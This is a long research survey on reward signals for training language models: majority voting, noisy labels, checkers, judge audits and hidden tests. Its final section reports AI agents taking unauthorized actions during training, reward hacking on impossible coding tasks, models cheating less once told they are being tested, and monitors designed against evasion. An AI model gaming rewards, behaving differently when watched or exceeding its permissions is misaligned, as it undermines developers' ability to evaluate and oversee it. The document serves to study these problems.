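Before training, the alignment between majority-vote errors in the 4-billion-parameter model was 0.0002–0.0004, about what a random reward would produce. The errors were still unrelated by this measure at steps 10 and 20.

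Wilson and colleagues then compared true-label and majority-vote updates in five Qwen and Llama models before any training. Even two true-label updates differ when they come from different questions, so the comparison had to correct for that difference. In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, two true-label updates had a cosine of 0.842, two majority-vote updates had 0.831, and one of each had 0.834. Dividing 0.834 by the geometric mean of the other two gives 0.997, an estimate of the cosine between the two kinds of update with unlimited questions. For all five models, this estimate was 1 within the margin of error.

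### Random mistakes and mistakes that follow a rule

The clearest evidence comes from a test in which Wilson and colleagues deliberately flipped some of the true rewards, so that some correct answers earned 0 and some wrong ones earned 1. Both versions of the test used the same answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter model. One version flipped the rewards for randomly chosen answers, and the other flipped them for the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones.

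| Reward | Answers with the wrong reward | Cosine with the true-label update |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| Flipped at random | 31% | 1.04 |
| Flipped by length | 10% | 0.77 |
| Flipped by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Flipped by length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

(The estimates above 1 are sampling error.)

Flipping rewards at random shrinks the expected update but doesn't change its direction. If 20% of rewards are flipped, correct answers receive 0.8 on average and wrong ones receive 0.2. The difference is 0.6 instead of 1, so the expected update is 60% as long.

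Flipping labels by length favors short answers on every question, and these small biases add up, as lowballing did in LIBOR. At a 20% error rate, the cosine between the update and the one that true labels would give fell to 0.287. At 31%, it was slightly negative. A reward for length alone produced an even lower cosine, −0.415.

A learned reward model, which is a kind of judge, had a cosine of 0.982, so its updates pointed almost the right way. But its error was similar from question to question, so larger batches wouldn't remove it. The same was true of a reward for confidence. After an adjustment for answer length, its cosine was at least 0.94 on the Qwen models but only 0.76–0.79 on the two Llama models.

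These cosines describe the direction of a single update before training. Nobody trained a model on the flipped rewards, but Rahman and colleagues trained models on a related kind of error. They replaced the true labels of some questions with the model's own most common wrong answer, which is what a wrong majority vote would reward.

With up to 30% of labels wrong, most models did about as well as with correct labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even with 70% wrong. But Llama models became less accurate at 50%, as did a Qwen model on puzzles about graphs and grids. So errors specific to each question can also reduce accuracy, at least when they are common and training repeats the same questions. In mathematics, the Llama model's reward rose almost as fast with wrong labels as with correct ones, which suggests that it was memorizing the wrong labels.

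### What twenty steps can't settle

Wilson and colleagues did two runs of 26 steps each and report results up to step 20. Even in that short time, the model trained on true labels pulled ahead. The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems on which the most frequent of 64 answers was correct.

| Before training | Majority vote | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| 74.7% | 77.2% | 84.5% |

Training with majority votes as the reward raised the accuracy of single answers by about 24 percentage points, compared with about 26 for true labels. Majority voting therefore mostly made the model give its usual answer more consistently, while true labels also did more to improve that answer.

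Doubling the number of questions per step didn't clearly close the gap between the two runs. If unrelated errors within each batch had caused the gap, a larger batch should have narrowed it. The errors may instead build up from one step to the next. Over nine steps, Wilson and colleagues found that errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, though more slowly than the true-label updates. Nine steps are too few to predict what would happen over several hundred.

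Even this short run showed signs of trouble. At the start, the share of answers to the training questions that matched the majority was 9 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. This average reward gap grew to 15 points when the model was trained on majority votes but stayed at 9–10 when it was trained on true labels. After step 15, the majority-vote model's output also became much more random, and the study doesn't analyze what followed.

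### Repeated questions

Training conditions can determine whether majority-vote training improves a model or makes it worse. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters became worse at mathematics in Rahman and colleagues' run. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the same model rose from 47.0% to 51.0% on MATH-500, close to the 51.8% it reached with one method of training on true labels. It also improved in a third study that Wilson and colleagues cite.

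One difference is the choice of questions. Rahman and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly between 1 and 15 times out of 16, and spread them evenly over that range. The model's majority answer would therefore have been wrong on many of them.

The studies also differ in how often the model saw each question. Wilson and colleagues had about 29,000 questions, and 26 steps would use fewer than 7,000, so no question had to be repeated. In the science run that ended with the answer 0, each step used 64 of 1,024 questions, so by step 500 the model had seen each one about 31 times.

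Repeating a question during training gives a wrong answer more chances to be reinforced. In the example with 31 and 41, one update raises the probability of 31 from 45% to 55%. If the question doesn't come up again, later batches of other questions can still improve the model's arithmetic. But if it keeps coming up, 31 becomes more likely to win the vote each time it wins.

A small set of questions makes this worse, because each question then has more influence over its own answer. That influence is below 1% at practical batch sizes, but Wilson and colleagues put it at 3–10% for two Qwen models and 30% for a Llama model when a batch has only eight questions.

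Repetition may explain why agreement behaved differently in two of the studies. In Wilson and colleagues' short run on thousands of questions, agreement rose almost as fast under true labels as under majority voting. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 30 AIME questions, it rose much faster under majority voting than under true labels. The models and run lengths also differed, so repetition may not be the only reason.

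### A race that ends early

When training repeats a question, chance in the first few votes can decide which answer eventually wins. Suppose the model answers 31 with a probability of 45% and 41 with a probability of 40%, and each vote uses eight samples. At the start, 41 appears more often than 31 in about 36% of votes, and a few early wins could make it the favorite. But once 31 has reached 86% and 41 has fallen to 10%, 41 appears more often in only about one vote in a thousand.

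Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derived the probability of each outcome. In the simplest case, where updating one answer doesn't affect the others except by changing their share of the total, two answers start close together and

chance that the runner-up wins = chance that a standard normal number exceeds (initial gap ÷ noise)

The gap is the difference between the logarithms of the two answers' probabilities. The noise comes from random variation in the votes and is larger when the training steps are larger. If the two answers start with equal probability, each wins half the time. The runner-up wins 31% of the time if the gap is half as large as the noise, and 2% of the time if the gap is twice as large as the noise.

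In a real model, updates to the less likely answers also change the probabilities of the two most likely ones. If the top answer has more in common with those less likely answers than the runner-up does, it loses probability when they do, and the runner-up can become more likely to win. When Hwang and colleagues ignored this effect, their formula predicted actual training badly.

They tested a fuller version by training three models on multiple-choice questions, with up to 64 questions in a run. The predictions they made before training were more accurate than a statistical model fitted to the results afterwards. They treated a question as decided once one answer reached 95% probability. In the sets they kept training for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions changed its winning answer.

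This seems to conflict with the 13 problems on which Wilson and colleagues saw a wrong majority become correct, but the model never trained on those problems, so no reward reinforced its wrong answers. The tasks also differed, since Hwang and colleagues' models answered with a single token and no written reasoning, whereas the mathematics models wrote out their solutions. A better method of solving one problem can help with another, but it may carry over less easily when the answer is just a letter.

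### Mistakes that many questions share

Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail when the same mistake affects many questions, as with widely held misconceptions, but they did not test it on such questions.

If a model usually adds correctly but makes a different slip on each difficult sum, rewarding one slip does little to encourage the others. But if it regularly forgets to carry the 1, many of its wrong majority answers come from that habit. Rewarding 31 instead of 41 for 17 + 24 then makes similar mistakes more likely on other sums, and a larger batch contains more sums on which the habit is rewarded.

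The answer 0 may have spread in the same way. Once it wins the vote on some questions, training makes it more likely on every question, so it can start winning on others. This is an interpretation, because Rahman and colleagues didn't measure whether the errors pushed the model in the same direction. It would explain how a model could keep deriving correct results and still end each solution with the same wrong answer.

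Two other studies, as Wilson and colleagues describe them, suggest that these limits are not specific to one set of questions. He, Zuo and colleagues' *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that rewards based on a model's own output can reinforce its existing preferences whether or not they are correct. Jin and colleagues' *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that training on code can improve a model and then make it collapse.

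### Gains from rewards that ignore the answer

A gain in accuracy is weak evidence that a model learned anything from the majority vote. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Shao and colleagues (2025) in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well as true labels. Wilson and colleagues cite the same work as a reason for caution about their own training runs, which used only a Qwen model.

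Rahman and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics gained about 30 percentage points on MATH-500 after training on just eight questions with their true answers. A run with 2,048 questions had gained no more by the same training step. Eight answers contain very little mathematics, so training was probably bringing out skills the model already had. Some Qwen models also improved when almost all their training labels were wrong.

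Researchers can check for this by training the same model on random rewards. When FuturixAI did so, accuracy barely rose, so most of the gain from training with its judge depended on the judge's scores.

The cosines that Wilson and colleagues measured are better evidence than the gains, because they don't depend on how much a model improves. The update from a random reward had an average cosine near 0 with the update from true labels, while the update from majority voting had a cosine close to 1, including on two Llama models. So at least before training, the vote contained information about which answers were correct. The gains in Shafayat and colleagues' Llama and DeepSeek runs are small, at about 6 and 3 percentage points, but they are more informative than those in the Qwen runs.

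## Tests of partial ground truth in training and evaluation

In the majority-vote runs that collapsed, the reward used no ground truth. Many developers can use some without labeling every question. They may be able to buy true labels for a tenth of the questions, run a program that checks part of each solution, or have experts audit a few hundred answers. Researchers have tested how much this partial ground truth helps.

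### A few true labels among many votes

The simplest mixture rewards answers using true labels where they exist, and agreement among the model's own answers or its confidence elsewhere. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRAPO*, found that this adds little by itself. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged its accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems.

| Training questions | Average accuracy |
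|---|---|
| 45,000 without labels (best method) | 38.3% |
| 1,000 with labels | 39.4% |
| The same 1,000, plus 3,000 without labels, simply mixed | 40.0% |
| The same 1,000, plus 3,000 without labels, filtered by TRAPO | 42.6% |

Training on 1,000 questions with true labels worked slightly better than training on 45,000 unlabeled questions. With 4,000 labeled and 12,000 unlabeled questions, TRAPO did better on every test set than training with true labels for all 45,000.

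TRAPO first trains only on the labeled questions. For every question, labeled or not, it records how often the model's answers pass at each stage of training. An answer to a labeled question passes if it is correct, and an answer to an unlabeled one passes if it matches the majority answer. TRAPO then trains on the unlabeled questions whose records are most similar, by cosine similarity, to the average record of the labeled ones.

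Suppose the labeled questions go from 30% to 50% to 70%. An unlabeled question that goes from 20% to 40% to 60% has a cosine of 0.997 with that record, and one that falls from 70% to 50% to 30% has a cosine of 0.81. But agreement can also rise on a wrong answer. In the earlier example, training on majority votes raised the wrong answer 31 from 45% to 55% to 86%, which has a cosine of 0.996 with the labeled record. The filter therefore can't detect a mistake that the model is steadily learning. The gain of 2.6 points over simple mixing suggests that such mistakes were not common enough to spoil the method here.

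A thousand labels may not be enough for other models. The results in the table come from a Qwen model specialized in mathematics. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, only this kind of model improved under majority voting.

### Which labels to buy

TRAPO takes its labeled questions as given. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, asked which questions a developer should pay to label. They measure the value of a label by how much it would change the advantages that drive training:

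label value = √(sum over answers of (advantage under the true label − advantage under the vote)²)

Suppose the policy answers a question eight times, and 31 becomes the label because it is the most common answer, appearing four times. The label's usefulness depends on whether 31 is right and, if it isn't, on how many of the other four answers are correct.

| Case | Label value |
|---|---|
| 31 is right | 0 |
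| 31 is wrong, and no answer is correct | 2.83 |
| 31 is wrong, and one answer is correct | 4.70 |
| 31 is wrong, and three answers are correct | 5.33 |

A label helps most when the policy often finds the correct answer but a wrong answer gets more votes. If the policy never finds the correct answer, a label can only remove the reward for the wrong one.

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics. When the models trained on majority votes alone, accuracy rose and then fell sharply, and the share of majority answers that were correct was already declining before the fall. When the researchers removed the questions whose majority answer was wrong, training stayed stable. This is direct evidence that wrong majority answers cause the collapse in accuracy, even though their effects largely cancelled out in the 20 steps that Wilson and colleagues studied.

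Wang and colleagues then corrected only some of the wrong majorities. Correcting those with the highest label value produced the largest gain, while selecting them at random or by how the answers were distributed still ended in collapse.

A developer can't calculate a label's value without knowing the answers, so CARE, the practical version of the method, estimates it with two small classifiers. Their inputs are the length of the answers, the split of the vote and the model's internal state. One classifier estimates whether the majority is right, and the other estimates how many of the outvoted answers are correct. The developer then trains on the majority votes rated reliable, gets true labels for the questions where they are expected to matter most, and drops the rest. With labels for 20% of questions, CARE beat majority voting on mathematics and logic across several models and closed much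 of the gap to training with true labels for every question.

These comparisons use the best checkpoint, or saved version of the model, from each run. This overstates how well a run that peaks and then collapses would do in practice, because a developer needs true labels to identify the peak.

### Checkers that make mistakes

Suppose a checker approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If its errors are random, the training signal is 60% as strong as with true labels but points in the same direction, as it did for the randomly flipped rewards described earlier.

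Errors that follow a rule, such as favoring short answers, do more harm than random errors. Wilson and colleagues found this in all five of their models. In the smallest model, updates from the length-based errors were more than five times as closely aligned with one another as updates from true labels.

A checker can help even if it is quite poor. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a second model turns each solution into a short Python program, runs it, and approves the solution if the program's result matches the solution's final answer. An approved answer counts as, for example, five votes instead of one.

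For the children's pictures, the program would add 5, 8 and 28, get 41, and reject a solution that ended in 31. But because the program follows the solution's reasoning, it would probably miss a misreading of the question. If the policy's solution had Quincy drawing 20 more pictures than Randy, instead of 20 more than Peter, it would give 5 + 8 + 25 = 38, and the program would also get 38.

The table shows the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model.

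| Test set | Before training | Majority vote | Vote with tool checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| AMC | 28.6% | 48.9% | 50.9% |
| MATH-500 | 32.7% | 73.0% | 74.6% |

Tool checks improved on plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and test set. Many of the gains are smaller than the variation between runs, and five points on AIME is one and a half problems out of 30, but chance is unlikely to produce a gain in all 15.

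The checker's verdicts were right 73–75% of the time, but a checker that rejected every answer would have scored higher, because most of the answers were wrong. Only 25–39% of the answers the checker approved were correct, depending on the policy, and it approved 41–59% of the correct ones. It still helped, because an approved answer was more likely to be correct than an average one.

Discarding every unapproved answer is risky with a checker this weak. Suppose 30 of 64 answers are "41", 20 are "31", and the checker approves only a single "31". Then "31" wins if only approved answers count, but "41" wins by 30 to 24 if the approved answer counts as five votes. In the experiments, giving approved answers extra votes also worked more reliably than discarding the rest.

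Accuracy on AIME rose to 20.8% when the checking model could run code, but only to 18.3% with a model of the same size that couldn't. With a checking model of 0.5 billion parameters, the labels became less stable than those from plain voting. The largest gain came on logic puzzles, where a solver program tested whether each solution was consistent. Majority voting lowered accuracy on these puzzles from 52.1% to 48.6%, while voting with checks raised it to 78.5%.

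With 64 answers per question, the checks increased the amount of text the models had to process by 61%. But with 16 answers and checks, the models scored 20.0% on AIME, higher than with 64 answers and no checks, and processed 60% less text.

### Correcting a judge with a small audit

True labels can also correct a judge's estimate of how accurate a model is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced a general method for this in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). A judge grades a large number of answers, experts audit a small random sample of them, and the audit shows how far off the judge is on average:

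corrected accuracy = judge's pass rate − (share wrongly passed − share wrongly failed)

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. Of 200 audited answers, it wrongly passed 12% and wrongly failed 2%. The corrected accuracy is 80% − (12% − 2%) = 70%.

The uncertainty comes mostly from the audit:

standard error = √(variance of the judge's errors ÷ audited answers + variance of its verdicts ÷ all answers)

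If a wrongly passed answer counts as +1, a wrongly failed one as −1 and every other answer as 0, the variance of the errors is 0.12 + 0.02 − 0.10² = 0.13. The variance of the verdicts is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. The standard error is therefore √(0.13 ÷ 200 + 0.16 ÷ 10,000), or about 2.6 percentage points.

The audit alone would also give an estimate of about 70%, with a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 200), or 3.2 points. To reduce the standard error to 2.6 points without the judge's 10,000 verdicts, the experts would have to audit about 315 answers instead of 200, or 115 more.

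A bad judge can make the estimate worse. If the judge wrongly passed 20% and wrongly failed 10%, the correction would still be 10 points, but the standard error would be 3.8 points. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the verdicts less weight when they are less informative. In the original example, the best weight is about three quarters, which lowers the standard error to 2.5 points.

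The correction applies to the average and doesn't identify which of the other 9,800 answers the judge got wrong. It also can't repair a training reward, because training compares each answer with others to the same question, and subtracting 10 points from every score leaves those comparisons unchanged.

The audit also has to be recent. In Zhou's experiment, the judge's pass rate was 51 points above the true accuracy before training. Subtracting the same 51 points after training would have given an estimated accuracy of 43%, when only 20% of answers were correct.

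### Why a weak judge saves at most half the labels

How many labels a judge can save depends on the correlation r between its verdicts and the truth. With the best weight and an unlimited number of verdicts,

labels needed with the judge = (1 − r²) × labels needed without it

In the example, r² is 0.43, so at best the developer needs 57% as many labels.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

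An extreme case shows where the half comes from. Suppose a model answers 99 of 100 questions correctly, and its judge also gets 99 of 100 verdicts right. The most useful judge with that accuracy fails the one wrong answer and one correct answer, so only half of its failing verdicts are right, and r² is just under 0.5. When the model is less accurate, a judge that errs as often as the model does saves even fewer ground-truth labels.

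In the example with 10,000 answers, the judge is right about 86% of the time and the model 70% of the time, so the limit doesn't apply. It would apply if the model improved to 90% and the judge stayed the same. Developers therefore get the least help from judges on their newest models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues found that the actual savings were smaller than the limit allows.

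### Tests that stay hidden

True labels become a much weaker check once a developer trains towards them. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) models this as a game between an evaluator and a developer who wants a high score. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer gains nothing by improving at any others. If the evaluator draws tasks at random from a hidden pool, the developer does best by improving at everything that might come up.

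Each round reveals some of the pool. Suppose the developer starts with accurate beliefs about which tasks matter to society. After the evaluator has drawn m tasks out of F possible ones, the loss compared with the best possible model is at most

4B × m ÷ (m + F)

where B is the largest difference in score that two models could have on any task. With 1,000 possible tasks and 20 drawn per round, the limit is 0.36B after five rounds. The loss can never exceed B anyway, so the guarantee means nothing from the 17th round on.

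Drawing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the scores noisier, since the variance of a score is roughly inversely proportional to the number of tasks. Truong and colleagues conclude that an evaluator has to keep extending the pool to abilities it doesn't yet cover, rather than only making new draws from the same pool.

### Should the votes stay fixed?

A developer who trains on majority votes can count them once at the start or recount them at every step, and two studies seem to support opposite choices.

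Wilson and colleagues relabeled the answers from step 20 of their run with the majority answers of the untrained model. These old labels were 33% correct, nearly as accurate as new labels at 35%. But training on the old labels moved the model only 63% as far in the useful direction as true labels would have, compared with 98% for new labels.

In *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning*, Ni, Qiu and colleagues (2026) deliberately kept the votes fixed. Their 33-billion-parameter model solves a maze by generating a video of a path through it. They warn that if the votes changed during training, the model could settle on predictions that agree with each other but are wrong. For example, when asked to color in an object, it might leave the picture blank in every video.

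In the first stage, the model learned to imitate its own consensus, using only mazes where at least nine of ten videos followed the same path. This raised the share of valid solutions from 59.1% to 66.1%. In the second stage, the model was rewarded for videos that matched a new, frozen consensus from the improved model, which raised the share to 95.6%. The original model's most common path out of ten was valid 82.2% of the time, so the final model did better with one video than the original did with ten. Training with ground-truth rewards reached 98.9%.

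The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the figure of 63% mainly reflects a shorter step, which a developer can partly offset with a higher learning rate. The update's direction was also off, by about 25 degrees from the true-label update with old votes and 14 degrees with new ones, but it was still broadly right.

The studies also measured different things. Wilson and colleagues examined one early update, while Ni and colleagues wanted to prevent a failure that can take hundreds of steps to appear. Fixed votes stop a wrong answer from winning more votes as training reinforces it, but they keep every wrong answer that had a majority at the start. Ni and colleagues' main experiments don't include a run with changing votes, so they show that fixed votes can work but not that changing votes would have failed.

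Their two stages amount to one recount of the votes. A developer could recount more often and use a small set of true labels to check whether the new votes are more accurate than the old ones. Neither study tested this.

Judges also go out of date. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair. Some judges were trained on answers from older models, which solved 17–26% of a set of mathematics problems, and others on answers from newer models, which solved 42–50%. Across all nine combinations of three judge models and three training methods, judges trained on the newer answers were better at grading new answers than those trained on the older ones, by 0.3 to 7.6 percentage points.

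Those judges lost little on the older answers, where they ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better. Retraining a judge this way adds new true labels, unlike recounting the votes, which adds only the model's latest judgments.

### When three judges count as fewer

Developers often combine several judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel. How well this works depends on how similar the mistakes are. If m equally noisy judges have errors with a correlation of r, their average is as precise as that of

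m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, three judges are worth 1.5 independent ones and ten are worth 1.8. No number of them is worth more than two.

Models do make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. This is consistent with Zhou's panel, in which three judges together accepted almost as many wrong answers as the strictest of them did alone.

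How similar the errors are can depend on the task. Ni and colleagues also had their model mark a target object in a picture, or leave the picture unchanged if it had no target. When there was no target, the model nearly always marked something, but in a different place each time, so requiring nine of ten videos to agree on the place raised accuracy from 48.4% to 98.7%.

When the task was to color in an object, the mistakes overlapped much more. Even among pixels colored in all ten videos, only 64.6% belonged to the right object.

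The formula covers only errors that vary from judge to judge. A preference that every judge shares stays in the average, as lowballing did in LIBOR.

### Changing the layout to test the judge

A developer can look for a known bias without true labels by changing a feature that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the score moves. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, rewrite each answer five times with a different layout and the same meaning, and five times with different wording and the same layout. They then calculate

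format share = average drop from new layouts ÷ (average drop from new layouts + average drop from new wording)

and flag the answer if the share is above about 0.6. If an answer loses 0.30 points without its headings and bullet points but only 0.10 when reworded, the share is 0.75 and the test flags it. With drops of 0.08 and 0.15, the share is 0.35 and the answer passes. The ratio is hard to interpret if rewording raises the score. In one of the paper's own examples of an exploited judge, the two figures are 0.31 and −0.12, which gives a share of 1.6.

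The full system adds two other detectors. One tracks how closely the judge's scores follow human ratings, and the other looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. Akter and colleagues tested the system on 1,200 examples that people had labeled, of which about 17% exploited the judge. The paper's headline figures, 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall, equal those for the best of eight combinations of task and judge. Another table gives 71.7% and 75.2%, which fits the average of the eight. At the lower rates, the system would catch about 154 of 205 cases and wrongly flag about 61 other answers.

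In one set of runs, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints, and the system raised an alarm at the fourth. Across all the runs, the alarm typically came three checkpoints before people noticed that the answers had become worse.

The layout test is much weaker on other problems. The table shows the share of cases that each detector caught.

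| Problem | Layout test | Tracking human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Tricks that depend on layout | 76% | 48% |
| Confident false statements | 14% | 70% |
| Agreeing with whatever the user believes | 12% | 67% |
| Invented citations | 18% | 71% |

The layout test would probably have caught the policy that fooled GPT-4 with headings and invented context. It would probably have missed the solution with the 31, which looked like any other solution. The detector that catches false statements needs up-to-date human ratings, so the stress test doesn't remove the need for an outside check.

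Akter and colleagues also used the alarms during training. When one went off, they penalized the suspicious format, changed the judge or filtered the data. The trained model's answers then won 60.4% of human comparisons, up from 52.1%. But once an alarm affects the reward, a policy can learn to avoid setting it off. The layout test's precision fell to 65.9% when it was tested on attacks designed to evade it.

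### Grading an investment before the returns arrive

Sometimes ground truth arrives too late to train on. Suppose an investment strategy beats the market by 2% a year on average, and its yearly results vary around that with a standard deviation of 10%. After T years, the standard error of its average return is 10% ÷ √T, so it would take 100 years for the 2% advantage to be twice the standard error.

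*ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested whether model judges can grade investment decisions before the returns are known. Four language models each received an hour of cryptocurrency prices, chose trades and explained their reasons. Three judges scored 1,000 of these explanations from 1 to 5 on six criteria.

The judges' average agreement was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, well above the 0.4 that Chang and colleagues had decided beforehand would be enough to publish a result. But they had also planted 100 explanations whose quality they knew.

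| Explanations | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.35 |
| Planted: short and correct | 1.54 |
| Planted: long, confident and wrong | 1.44 |

The judges rejected the confident nonsense but gave the short, correct explanations almost the same score. A developer who checked only whether the judges agreed with each other would have missed this error, because the judges shared the bias.

Chang and colleagues describe it as a penalty for explanations shorter than about 60 words, but length alone can't be the reason. About 84% of the ordinary explanations by Google's Gemini were that short, and Gemini's average score was within 0.03 points of the averages for two models that rarely or never wrote such short ones. The planted explanations must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how they set out their reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't separate these possibilities.

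The judges agreed much less, at 0.20, on whether an explanation took account of limits on cash and borrowing. Chang and colleagues rewrote that criterion to require explicit arithmetic, such as the cash left after a trade, and had one judge rescore a sample. In the rescoring, Alibaba's Qwen model replaced Anthropic's Claude at the top on that criterion. A program could check much of this arithmetic exactly on the day of the trade, without waiting for the returns.

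When the first returns arrive, a developer can use them to audit the judge's earlier scores. But short-term trades finish first, so the audit would reveal little about how well the judge scores investments meant to last ten years. The LIBOR+ prototype had a similar problem when only the strongest banks were borrowing for six months.

### What each anchor catches and misses

The costs in the table come from the studies above and would differ for other models and tasks.

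| Anchor | Catches | Costs | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels for some questions | Wrong majorities on those questions, and some doubtful votes on others | 1,000–4,000 labels in one study, 20% of questions in another | Wrong answers on unlabeled questions that look as if the model is learning them normally |
| Tool check | Slips in calculation | 61% more text for the same number of answers | Misread questions |
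| Random audit of a judge | The judge's average bias | A few hundred expert labels, repeated as the policy changes | Which of the other answers are wrong |
| Hidden tests | Training aimed at published tasks | New kinds of task, and noisier scores | Abilities that nobody thought to test |
| Fixed votes | Wrong answers that gain votes during training | Shorter and slightly less accurate updates | Answers that were wrong from the start |
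| Retrained judge | Mistakes in grading newer models | New true labels for each generation of models | Weaknesses absent from the new examples |
| Panel of judges | Mistakes that only one judge makes | One more verdict per judge | Mistakes the judges share |
| Layout test | Scores that depend on format | About 2% more computation for the full system | False statements in an ordinary format |
| Planted examples | Biases that someone suspects | Writing examples of known quality | Biases that nobody suspects |
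| Waiting for the outcome | Decisions that turn out badly | Months or years | Differences smaller than luck |

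## What developers report from large-scale training

The experiments so far mostly used small models and short runs. Developers train far larger models on many kinds of reward at once, and outsiders know about that training mainly from what developers publish.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused part of its training for several weeks after its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) took unauthorized actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the pause covered higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the tasks, tools and scoring rules a model trains with). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both named their environments as a source of the problem. A model can learn to earn the reward in a way its developers didn't intend, which is called reward hacking.

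Anthropic installed a classifier to monitor the model in these environments before most of the training resumed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Some high-risk environments stayed paused until people could review them.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Even an exact check can reward cheating. If a developer tests a sorting program on three lists, a model can pass by writing a program that recognizes those lists and returns stored answers.

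One way to measure this is to give a model tasks that it can't complete honestly. For example, the tests might demand a result that contradicts the instructions, so any program that passes must have cheated. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the following rates. (A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model.)

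| Impossible task | Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer | No warning | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer | Told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every row, but it still cheated on a fifth of the coding tasks after a warning. These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary work, where a model can usually pass by doing the task. They also come from special tests, so they don't measure how much reward the models earned by cheating during training. Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 covers training and impossible tasks in separate sections. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews both sections in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

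The newest models seem to cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found this for models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives similar results from an outside tester. On tasks that each offered a tempting shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5.

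The tester then took a task on which Fable 5.2 did cheat and added one line to tell the model that the task was part of a test of its behavior. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice stresses that these results are tentative, and they come from a couple of days' work. But if a model cheats less when it recognizes a test, tests will understate how often it cheats otherwise.

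Anthropic has evidence that its models often recognize tests. In 43% of the transcripts from one of its audits, a model judge concluded that Mythos 5.2 had internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

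Training can also hide cheating instead of removing it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that selecting against the reward hacking a developer observes might push a model towards kinds that are harder to notice. A developer could check for this by training two copies of a model, one with the correction and one without, and testing both for kinds of cheating that the correction didn't target. A system card usually describes only the released model, so it lacks this comparison.

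The company that writes the card also sells the model and decides what to disclose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on what the company redacted, and lists as one limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own model's cheating, so a high reported rate is more convincing than a low one.

### What a proof checker leaves open

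Proof checkers are much harder to fool than tests for code. Lean, for example, is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, regardless of how confident its tone is or how neat its layout. The proof has to be in a formal language, but once Lean accepts it, its correctness is guaranteed, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2*.

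Models can now write very long formal proofs. In 2025, a system called Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad this way. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

The main remaining weakness is that the statement to be proved may be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone translates it into Lean but leaves out "positive," the statement becomes false, because x = 0, y = 1 and z = 1 is a solution, so no proof of it can earn a reward.

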